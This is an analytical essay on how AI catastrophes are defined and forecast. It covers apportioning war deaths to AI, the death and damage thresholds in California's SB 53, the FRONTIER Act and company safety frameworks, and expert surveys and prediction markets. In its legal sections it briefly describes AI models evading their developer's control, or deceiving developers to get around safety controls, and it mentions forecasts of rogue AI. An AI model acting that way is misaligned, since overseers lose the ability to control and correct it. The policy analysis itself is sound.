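The hardest question is whether the strike would have happened without AI. The false entry was already in the database, and a human planner could have picked the same building. American forces have made deadly errors without AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. In a slower campaign, somebody might have checked the site, or the planners might never have reached it.

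The strike killed 156 people, enough for Manifold's single-incident question, which gives an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware as an example. But such a strike qualifies only if it would not have happened under manual direction, and nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether this one would have.

### Whose deaths are they in a war that AI helped to start or fight?

Investigators in Minab have to explain what happened at one building on one morning, but a world war involves millions of decisions, and many of the records might not survive it. If an AI system gave a false warning of an attack, two governments went to war over it, and 30 million people died, investigators could attribute all, some or none of those deaths to AI.

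The argument for attributing all the deaths to the warning is that the war would not have happened without it. But the same reasoning attributes all the deaths to every other necessary cause. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near the man who then shot the archduke. If the First World War would not have happened without that turn, then by this reasoning the driver caused 15 to 22 million deaths. This may be acceptable as a statement about causes, but it doesn't help divide the deaths among them.

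The argument for counting none of the deaths is that governments chose to fight. Manifold's question on rogue AI excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, with war as the example. This rule gives clear answers, but it removes one of only two triggers that could directly kill tens of millions of people. It also treats a leader who responds to a false warning the same as one who starts a war with accurate information.

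The remaining option is to count some of the deaths, which requires a way to calculate AI's share. The simplest is its marginal contribution, the number of deaths with AI minus the number there would have been without it. If AI-guided weapons raised the toll of a war from 25 to 30 million, AI's contribution would be five million. It could also be negative, if more accurate targeting reduced civilian deaths.

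Marginal contributions do not add up to the total harm when causes work together. Suppose the false warning alone would have led to a border war with two million deaths, and a network of alliances, harmless by itself, turned it into a war with 30 million. Without the warning, 30 million fewer people would have died, and without the alliances, 28 million fewer. The two contributions add up to 58 million, almost twice the number of people who died.

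The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. The warning adds 2 million deaths if it comes first and 30 million if it comes after the alliances. The alliances add nothing if they come first and 28 million if they come second:

AI's share = (2 + 30) / 2 = 16 million

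Alliances' share = (0 + 28) / 2 = 14 million

The shares depend on which causes someone lists. Adding one government's decision to fight as another necessary cause lowers AI's share from 16 million to about 10.3 million. Adding the other government's decision too lowers it to about 7.7 million, which would put the event below a threshold of ten million even though nothing about the war had changed.

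Another approach is to use probabilities. If the chance of a war in some decade was 10% without AI and 15% with it, AI accounts for a third of the risk:

AI's share = (15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

For a war with 30 million deaths, AI's share would be ten million. Epidemiologists use this kind of calculation to estimate what share of lung cancer is due to smoking, but they can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, while nobody can compare large numbers of worlds with and without AI. If the chance of war without AI was 5%, AI's share would be 20 million deaths, and if it was 14%, two million. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ by far more than that.

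A definition has to settle whether AI's part was large enough, not its exact share. The most workable rule is probably that AI must have added at least the threshold number of deaths. With a threshold of ten million, a war that killed 30 million people would qualify if it would not have started without a false warning from AI. It would not qualify if 25 million of those people would have died anyway. Nor would a war in which AI raised the toll from 9.9 to 10.1 million. The label would then describe AI's effect on the death toll and leave blame to courts and historians.

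This rule still requires an estimate of a war that never happened. The estimate would be easiest if records showed that a false alarm had set off a nuclear exchange within the hour, and much harder if both sides had used AI in their drones for five years.

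## Why laws and company policies set a much lower bar

Laws on catastrophic AI risk avoid much of the difficulty of counting deaths and tracing them to AI, because most of the duties they impose apply before anyone has been hurt. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to assess "catastrophic risk" and publish how they manage it. The law's definition covers the risk of a disaster that kills 51 people.

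### California's definition, clause by clause

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several things listed in the bill. This definition is taken from an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

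Legislators first considered a threshold twice as high. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, lists it as more than 100 people. Other clauses also changed before the bill became law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, copies much of the Californian wording but changes some of those clauses again.

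| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Loss of more than $1 billion | Rights in money or property | Property | Property, but not falls in share value |
| What counts as one event | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | AI attacks or assists an attacker | AI attacks without meaningful human oversight | The same, plus non-public help with cyber weapons |
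| Break-in to a model's weights | Reportable by itself | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable by itself |

The final law has a lower death threshold than the draft, but it defines a single event more narrowly. Suppose an AI agent steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. This would have been one scheme under the draft, but a company could argue that under the law it was 200,000 separate incidents, each far too small to qualify.

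"Property" includes intangible property, so it is unclear whether a fall in share prices could count. The FRONTIER Act settles this by excluding lost equity value, so a repeat of the DeepSeek sell-off would not qualify. Neither text mentions lost output. A month-long blackout that broke no equipment could cost a country far more than $1 billion and still do little damage to property in the ordinary sense.

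The causal test is loose. A model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its main cause, and the law doesn't require proof that the disaster would not have happened without the model. If an AI system designed a faulty bridge and an engineer approved the design, the AI could still have materially contributed to the disaster.

The list of conduct is much stricter, and it covers three kinds of case:

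- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The hypothetical attack on a dozen power grids would probably qualify if the criminals gave their AI agent a target and left it alone. It probably would not if they approved each step, even with 40,000 people dead in the first month. The July draft would have covered both versions because it included assistance with a cyberattack.

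The list also leaves out most wars. If a false warning from an AI system led to a conventional war that killed 30 million people, the system would not have helped with any of the listed weapons, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. If the war became nuclear, a lawyer might argue that the system had assisted in the release of a nuclear weapon. The law's threshold for deaths is very low, but it would not cover some disasters on the scale of a world war, however many people they killed.

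Three exclusions narrow it further. The first covers information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second covers harm from the model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is "lawful activity of the federal government", which would exclude an American nuclear launch based on bad AI advice if the launch was lawful.

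The strike on the school in Minab killed three times as many people as SB 53's threshold requires. But people approved the targets, and the law's list does not include advice on where to aim conventional missiles. SB 53 would therefore probably not cover the strike even if an AI model had recommended the school and a court later found the attack unlawful.

### When a company has to tell the authorities

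SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that fall below the 50-person threshold. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around safety controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

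SB 53 is weak on stolen models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Yet if a terrorist group stole the weights of a model that could help to design a virus, SB 53 would not require a report of the theft until someone was hurt. For a disaster that might kill millions, a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself.

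New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The amended act lowers the threshold to 50 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk", its category for the largest risks, without a casualty figure. The definition rests on a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that EU rules include risks the American bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. They also cover models trained with less computing power than the American bills usually require, and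 regulators can designate smaller models individually.

One death is enough to count as a "serious incident" under the EU's rules. So is serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines according to the kind of harm: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most of the rest. A single death and a pandemic therefore have the same deadline, which makes some sense because nobody may know in the first ten days which of the two has begun.

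### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill was pending before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*.

The bill's main addition is a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who would alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding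 an imminent risk.

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act accounts for how large a catastrophe might be. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A 1% chance of 100 deaths amounts to one expected death, while a 1% chance of 50 million deaths amounts to 500,000. Both can count as catastrophic risks, but the second needs far greater benefits to justify it. But the bill gives no figure for an unacceptable probability. A company that expected its model to cure several major diseases could therefore use the same calculation to defend a very large risk.

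The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, a provision aimed at laws like SB 53. Trahan had revised the bill by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes her version as one of three serious bills in Congress, alongside a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

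Senate negotiators have been working on a different approach, a "duty of care". Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

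The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the November election. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, still thought a deal was a long way off. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has announced her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The framework creates no duties unless it becomes law.

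### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

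Some critics objected to the threshold, whose figures come from California's law and also appear in the FRONTIER Act. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage was apparently not a problem. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts. But moving the threshold to 40 or 60 deaths would change very little, because nobody can predict that a model will kill 49 people and not 51.

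Safety advocates had stronger objections to the procedure. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. The court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

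The evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Because the draft would override some state laws and prevent the Commerce Department from setting safety standards, only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

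Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said they represented a framework the company had promoted since June. After the backlash, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

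The June framework, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The leaked draft, by contrast, requires the risk to be imminent, which could matter much more than the number of deaths. A 90% chance that a model will kill 60 people next week is plainly imminent, but a 1% chance that it will help someone kill 20 million people within five years may not be, even though the expected toll is 200,000. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same problem, but the Act's verifiers would also have to consider risks that are not yet imminent.

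### What the companies' own policies require

Company policies use higher thresholds than the laws, or none. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, set a financial threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but for harm to people it referred only to "many individuals". It also explicitly included existential risk. OpenAI has since specified thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

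Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023. The policy's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be something that would not have happened without the model. That is a much stricter causal test than the "material contribution" in SB 53. Within three years, Anthropic's draft bill also used "catastrophic" for a disaster with 51 deaths.

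Google DeepMind and Meta describe capabilities or scenarios instead of setting a death toll. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels if it could give attackers with limited resources enough help with a biological weapon to add expected harm "at severe scale". Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, lists outcomes that include the spread of high-impact biological weapons and widespread economic damage from scams. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios, unless it could reduce the risk.

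Defining capabilities is practical because a company can test whether a model helps a biology student plan an experiment, but it cannot test whether the resulting outbreak would kill 500 people or five million. However, outsiders then cannot tell how large a disaster the company is trying to prevent.

A complete statement of how much risk a company will accept needs both a severity and a probability. Aircraft regulators, for example, say a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. An equivalent rule for AI might limit the chance of an event with more than 1,000 deaths to one in 100,000 a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't pair a severity with a probability when outsiders reviewed it in December 2025. The legal definition in the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework uses the phrase "foreseeable and material", which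 doesn't specify a probability either.

### Reasons for a low threshold

The bar is lower mainly because a legal duty to test models, secure their weights and report warning signs is useful only if it begins before a disaster. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, he still agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". A higher threshold would also make it easier for companies to avoid these duties. A developer might admit that its model could contribute to 60 deaths but deny that ten million were foreseeable, and a court would have no past case to rely on in settling the argument.

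The same capability can also lead to a small disaster or an enormous one. Suppose a model gives two groups the same help in making a virus. One group releases a strain that spreads poorly, and 60 people die before doctors isolate the last patient. The other group's strain spreads easily before symptoms appear, and 20 million die. The outcomes differ because of the biology of the strain, the place of release and the speed of the response, most of which the developer could not know when it decided to release the model. A law meant to prevent only the larger outbreak would therefore have to regulate much the same models as a law meant to prevent both.

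Penalties also work better at this smaller scale. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which can punish a company for a misleading safety report. No fine could compensate for ten million deaths, and the company might no longer exist to pay one.

These arguments are convincing about when duties should begin. They give much less support to using the word "catastrophic" for everything above the threshold.

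### One word for very different disasters

A company can tell the public that a model's catastrophic risk is low without saying whether it means a chemical attack on a railway station or a pandemic. The two need different precautions, because filters that stop most amateur attackers may be good enough for the first, while a single success could be unacceptable for the second. If a developer reduced the chance of attacks with 100 deaths by 90% but did nothing about the risk of a rare pandemic, the expected number of catastrophes would fall sharply, but the expected number of deaths might hardly change.

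SB 53 does little to prevent this. Large developers have to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but one tier is enough. In its opening statement, the legislature refers to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", yet the reporting deadlines are the same for a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of 50 million. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by weighing magnitude, but it would apply in full only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

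Raising the threshold for "catastrophic risk" to ten million deaths would make the term more precise but the law much weaker. Adding a second, higher threshold would avoid that trade-off. OpenAI already uses one threshold for legal compliance and another for its most serious risks. In California, the legislature would have to make the change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" is not on its list.

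## How the threshold changes the forecast

In a 2026 survey, AI experts gave a 62% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 50 people by 2050, and a 2% chance that one would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The 50-death threshold is about the same as the one in California's law. A disaster on the scale of a world war falls between these two thresholds, and the published results include no forecast for it.

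### One panel, two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%.

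Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by these probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

Panellists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The order would probably be different for a disaster with tens of millions of deaths, because a weaponised virus could directly kill that many people and a cyberattack could not. Most of the 62% is therefore probably for events much smaller than a world war.

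The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people less than three months before the survey opened. The medians were far below 100%, so most panellists evidently either did not regard the strike as AI-driven or assumed that only later events counted.

Panellists forecast the higher threshold, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions. One was slow progress, with AI in 2030 only a capable assistant, and the other was rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' figures without either assumption.

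| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than 12 times as high for 2030. If these were the only two possibilities, the middle row would imply that experts gave rapid progress a probability of about 25% in their forecasts for 2030 and 2050, but 38% for 2100. These probabilities should match, because all three forecasts use the same scenarios for AI in 2030. Each expert could still have been consistent, because progress could also be moderate, and a group's medians don't have to fit together as one person's probabilities do.

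The panel's earlier work does not give the missing probability either. In a previous survey, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics pointed out that the experts had forecast other people's answers rather than the event itself.

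The median expert gave a catastrophe of the same size from any cause a 4.2% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also divided each person's forecast for AI by their forecast for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These shares depend partly on the causal test, since panellists who think AI would play a part in any catastrophe might count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe when others would not.

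In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before that could happen.

Wave 9 also covered harm that might not count under either threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even with slow progress, total losses from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion by about 2029. But they would come from separate crimes, many of which might not involve AI, so they would not be one AI-driven event.

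Experts also forecast a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is five times their forecast for a deadly AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario. Such a change might kill nobody, and AI might not be the cause, but a definition of disaster that included it could be much more likely to be met than one based on deaths.

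### Forecasts between the two thresholds

Metaculus and Manifold have questions at several intermediate thresholds. Metaculus combines people's forecasts into a community prediction. Manifold is a betting market, mostly for play money, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. The questions use different tests for whether AI caused the harm. For Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, an official report or a credible news article that blames AI is enough to meet the test.

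| Threshold | Deadline | Probability | Site and date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident | End of 2030 | 71% | Manifold, October 2025 |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion, from an AI malfunction | Before 2032 | 80% | Metaculus, January 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, from an AI malfunction | Before 2032 | 25% | Metaculus, early 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths blamed on AI | End of 2035 | 73% | Manifold, February 2026 |
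| 1 million deaths or $100 billion, including misuse | Before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, early 2025 |
| 1 million deaths, from rogue AI | By 2030 | 3% | Manifold, February 2026 |
| 1 million deaths, from rogue AI | By 2050 | 36% | Manifold, February 2026 |
| 1 million deaths or $1 trillion | Before 2070 | 44% | Manifold, early 2025 |

The two Metaculus questions about malfunctions have the same causal test and deadline, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the threshold. Raising it from 100 deaths to 1,000, and from $1 billion to $200 billion, lowers the forecast from 80% to 25%.

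Elsewhere in the table, other differences between questions can affect the forecast more than the threshold does. Two Manifold questions about a million deaths by 2030 have probabilities of 32% and 3%. The 32% question also counts misuse, war and financial damage. Traders even gave it a higher probability than a question about 100,000 deaths, because that question didn't count financial damage and excluded cases in which AI followed orders.

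Samotsvety's 2024 estimates avoid the problem with money because they count only direct deaths, but the threshold is still just one million deaths in a single year of the next ten. The group put the chance that AI would cause this at 10%, compared with 23% for war in general, 12% for a third world war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 2.2% for biological weapons and 0.6% for a financial crisis. These categories overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

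Samotsvety got its 10% for AI by combining six forecasters' estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. It used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest estimates than a plain average does. The plain average is 17%. One forecaster admitted that their estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%.

Another forecaster explained how they got 40%. They put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% with it and 20% without it:

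0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The calculation assumes that wars fought with AI count as AI disasters. Excluding them would lower both the 70% and the 20% even if the forecaster's expectations stayed the same, but the forecaster did not say by how much.

One of these forecasters came closest to a threshold based on a world war. In a comment, the forecaster cited Metaculus forecasts of about 10% each for a war between the United States and China and a war between Russia and NATO, and thought either war, if it happened, would have perhaps a 50% chance of killing more than ten million people. If the two wars are independent, the chance of at least one war that deadly is just under 10%. This figure covers wars from any cause, and the forecaster did not estimate how many AI would start or make worse.

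### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Changing one part of a question at a time gives a rough idea of how much it matters:

| What changes | Forecasts compared | Higher and lower figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Experts, by 2050: 50 deaths or $100 billion, and 10% of humanity | 62% and 2% | 31 |
| Deadline | Experts, 10% of humanity: by 2100 and by 2030 | 5% and 0.3% | 17 |
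| Pace of AI progress | Experts, 10% of humanity by 2030: rapid and slow | 1% and 0.08% | 12.5 |
| Cause | Experts, 10% of humanity by 2050: any cause and AI only | 4.2% and 2% | 2 |

These differences can explain why two groups of experts seem to disagree widely about the same year, even though both could be right. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities, about 70 times the 0.3% that the Wave 9 experts gave to an AI catastrophe. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic in that survey, while the Wave 9 threshold was more than 800 million deaths.

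The effect of the causal test is harder to isolate, because few pairs of questions differ only in what counts as caused by AI. The two Manifold forecasts of 32% and 3% differ by a factor of about 11, but part of that gap comes from the $100 billion alternative, and different people placed the bets, a year apart.

Differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a more than 160-fold difference on the same question.

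The worried group and the sceptics were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%. Because this question had both a lower threshold and a later deadline, we can't tell which change narrowed the gap more.

The participants' other answers suggest that timing mattered a lot. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for very advanced AI. That doubt is much less relevant to a disaster on the scale of a world war, which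 nearly everyone would survive, so the two groups might disagree less about how likely one is.

Different thresholds cannot explain every gap between forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Extinction is a much higher threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity, the threshold used in Wave 9, so Hubinger's figure should be lower than the Wave 9 experts' 2% for 2050. Instead, it is more than five times as high. Harford thinks such numbers are largely made up.

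Metaculus users also gave higher figures than the panel. They gave a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century. A related question by the user Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked whether AI would be responsible if such a catastrophe happened, and the median answer from 368 forecasters was 35%. Multiplying the two gives about 12%, compared with the Wave 9 experts' 5% by 2100. Metaculus's threshold is harder to reach because births offset deaths, so this gap too must have another explanation.

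Small details can also decide whether an event counts. Wave 9 experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

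### Why a world war's place between the thresholds is uncertain

The Wave 9 experts' figures, 62% for the lower threshold and 2% for the higher one, allow a guess at the probabilities for thresholds between them. On Richardson's scale, where each step means ten times as many deaths, the lower threshold is at 1.7 and the higher one at 8.9. The threshold suggested earlier for a world war, 1% of the people alive or about 83 million deaths, is one step below the higher threshold.

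There are two simple ways to fill the gap. The probability could fall by the same number of percentage points at each step, about 8.3, or it could fall by the same proportion, about 38%. Both methods match the experts' figures at the two ends, but they give very different results in the middle:

| Deaths | Same fall in percentage points | Same proportional fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 26% | 8% |
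| 10 million | 18% | 5% |
| 83 million | 10% | 3% |

Neither the survey nor the record of past wars gives a reason to prefer one column over the other. In Clauset's data, the number of wars falls by a factor of about 3.4 each time the threshold rises tenfold. If AI disasters followed that pattern, a 62% chance of 50 deaths would imply only about a 0.009% chance that a tenth of humanity would die. The experts' forecast is more than 200 times higher, so they evidently do not expect AI disasters to follow the same pattern as wars.

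A forecaster's probabilities at the two ends of the scale don't determine the probabilities in between, because different things could cause disasters at each end. Suppose two forecasters both publish 62% for the low end and 2% for the high end. One expects many ordinary accidents and a small chance that AI seizes power and kills nearly everyone. This forecaster thinks disasters that kill between a million and 800 million people are rare, and might give a 2.2% chance of at least 83 million deaths. The other thinks AI could easily help start a war between great powers, but very rarely one that kills a tenth of humanity, and might give 15%.

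Some forecasters expect the largest AI disasters to kill nearly everyone. The Metaculus community gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill at least 95%, although individual forecasts varied widely. A commenter on Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* argued that an AI or nuclear disaster that killed 100,000 people would quite likely kill billions. Some Wave 9 panellists, however, expected warnings to prevent the worst outcome. If governments usually act after a disaster with ten million deaths, forecasts should put more of the probability on intermediate death tolls.

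A disaster that kills 10% of humanity also passes the world-war threshold of 1%. An expert who gives the higher threshold a 2% probability must therefore give the world-war threshold at least 2%, provided the causal test and deadline are the same. The upper limit of 62% is much less useful. That forecast covers events that cost $100 billion without killing anyone, as well as events that cause 50 deaths.

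The best solution is to ask the same panel directly about one million, ten million and 83 million deaths, with the same deadline each time and no option to count financial losses instead. The panel should answer each question twice, once including wars that AI helped to start and once excluding them, because the causal test may affect the forecast as much as the death toll does in this range.

### Thin markets and bets nobody can collect

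Many of the market forecasts come from only a few people. At the latest available count, the question about rogue AI and a million deaths had eight traders, and the one about AI being blamed for 1,000 deaths had six. In markets this small, one confident trader can move the price a long way. The rogue-AI market's probabilities add up to 78% by the end of the century, but that figure is hardly a consensus. Other questions drew larger groups, with 71 traders on the Manifold question about a single incident and 136 forecasters on the Metaculus question about 100 deaths from a malfunction.

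Thin markets can also give inconsistent forecasts. In one Manifold series with few traders, the chance of an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people before 2029 stood at 56%, while the chance of one that killed at least 1,000 stood at 55%. The second figure can't be lower, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The one-point error is trivial, but even equal figures would leave no chance that the deadliest AI disaster in that period killed between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The traders had probably not compared the questions.

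Another problem with betting on human extinction is that nobody would be left to collect. Even if the true chance of extinction were 10%, a bet that paid $1 if it happened would be worth nothing to a trader who cared only about profit, so the price would be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a Manifold question about extinction before 2030 that closes in 2027 and returns everyone's stakes. Traders keep any profit from changes in the price. The probability there was 13%, compared with 5% on an ordinary question about the same outcome. The missing payoff may explain part of the difference, but Yudkowsky's question may also have attracted more people who share his fears.

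For a disaster the size of a world war, the risk that a trader dies before collecting hardly affects the fair price of a bet on it. If a disaster with a 10% chance killed 1% of people, a trader would have a 99% chance of surviving it, and the fair price of a bet paying $1 would fall from 10 cents to about 9.9. The greater worry is that the market, the banks or the currency might stop functioning. Distant deadlines also discourage careful betting, because a stake on the year 2100 could tie up money for decades.

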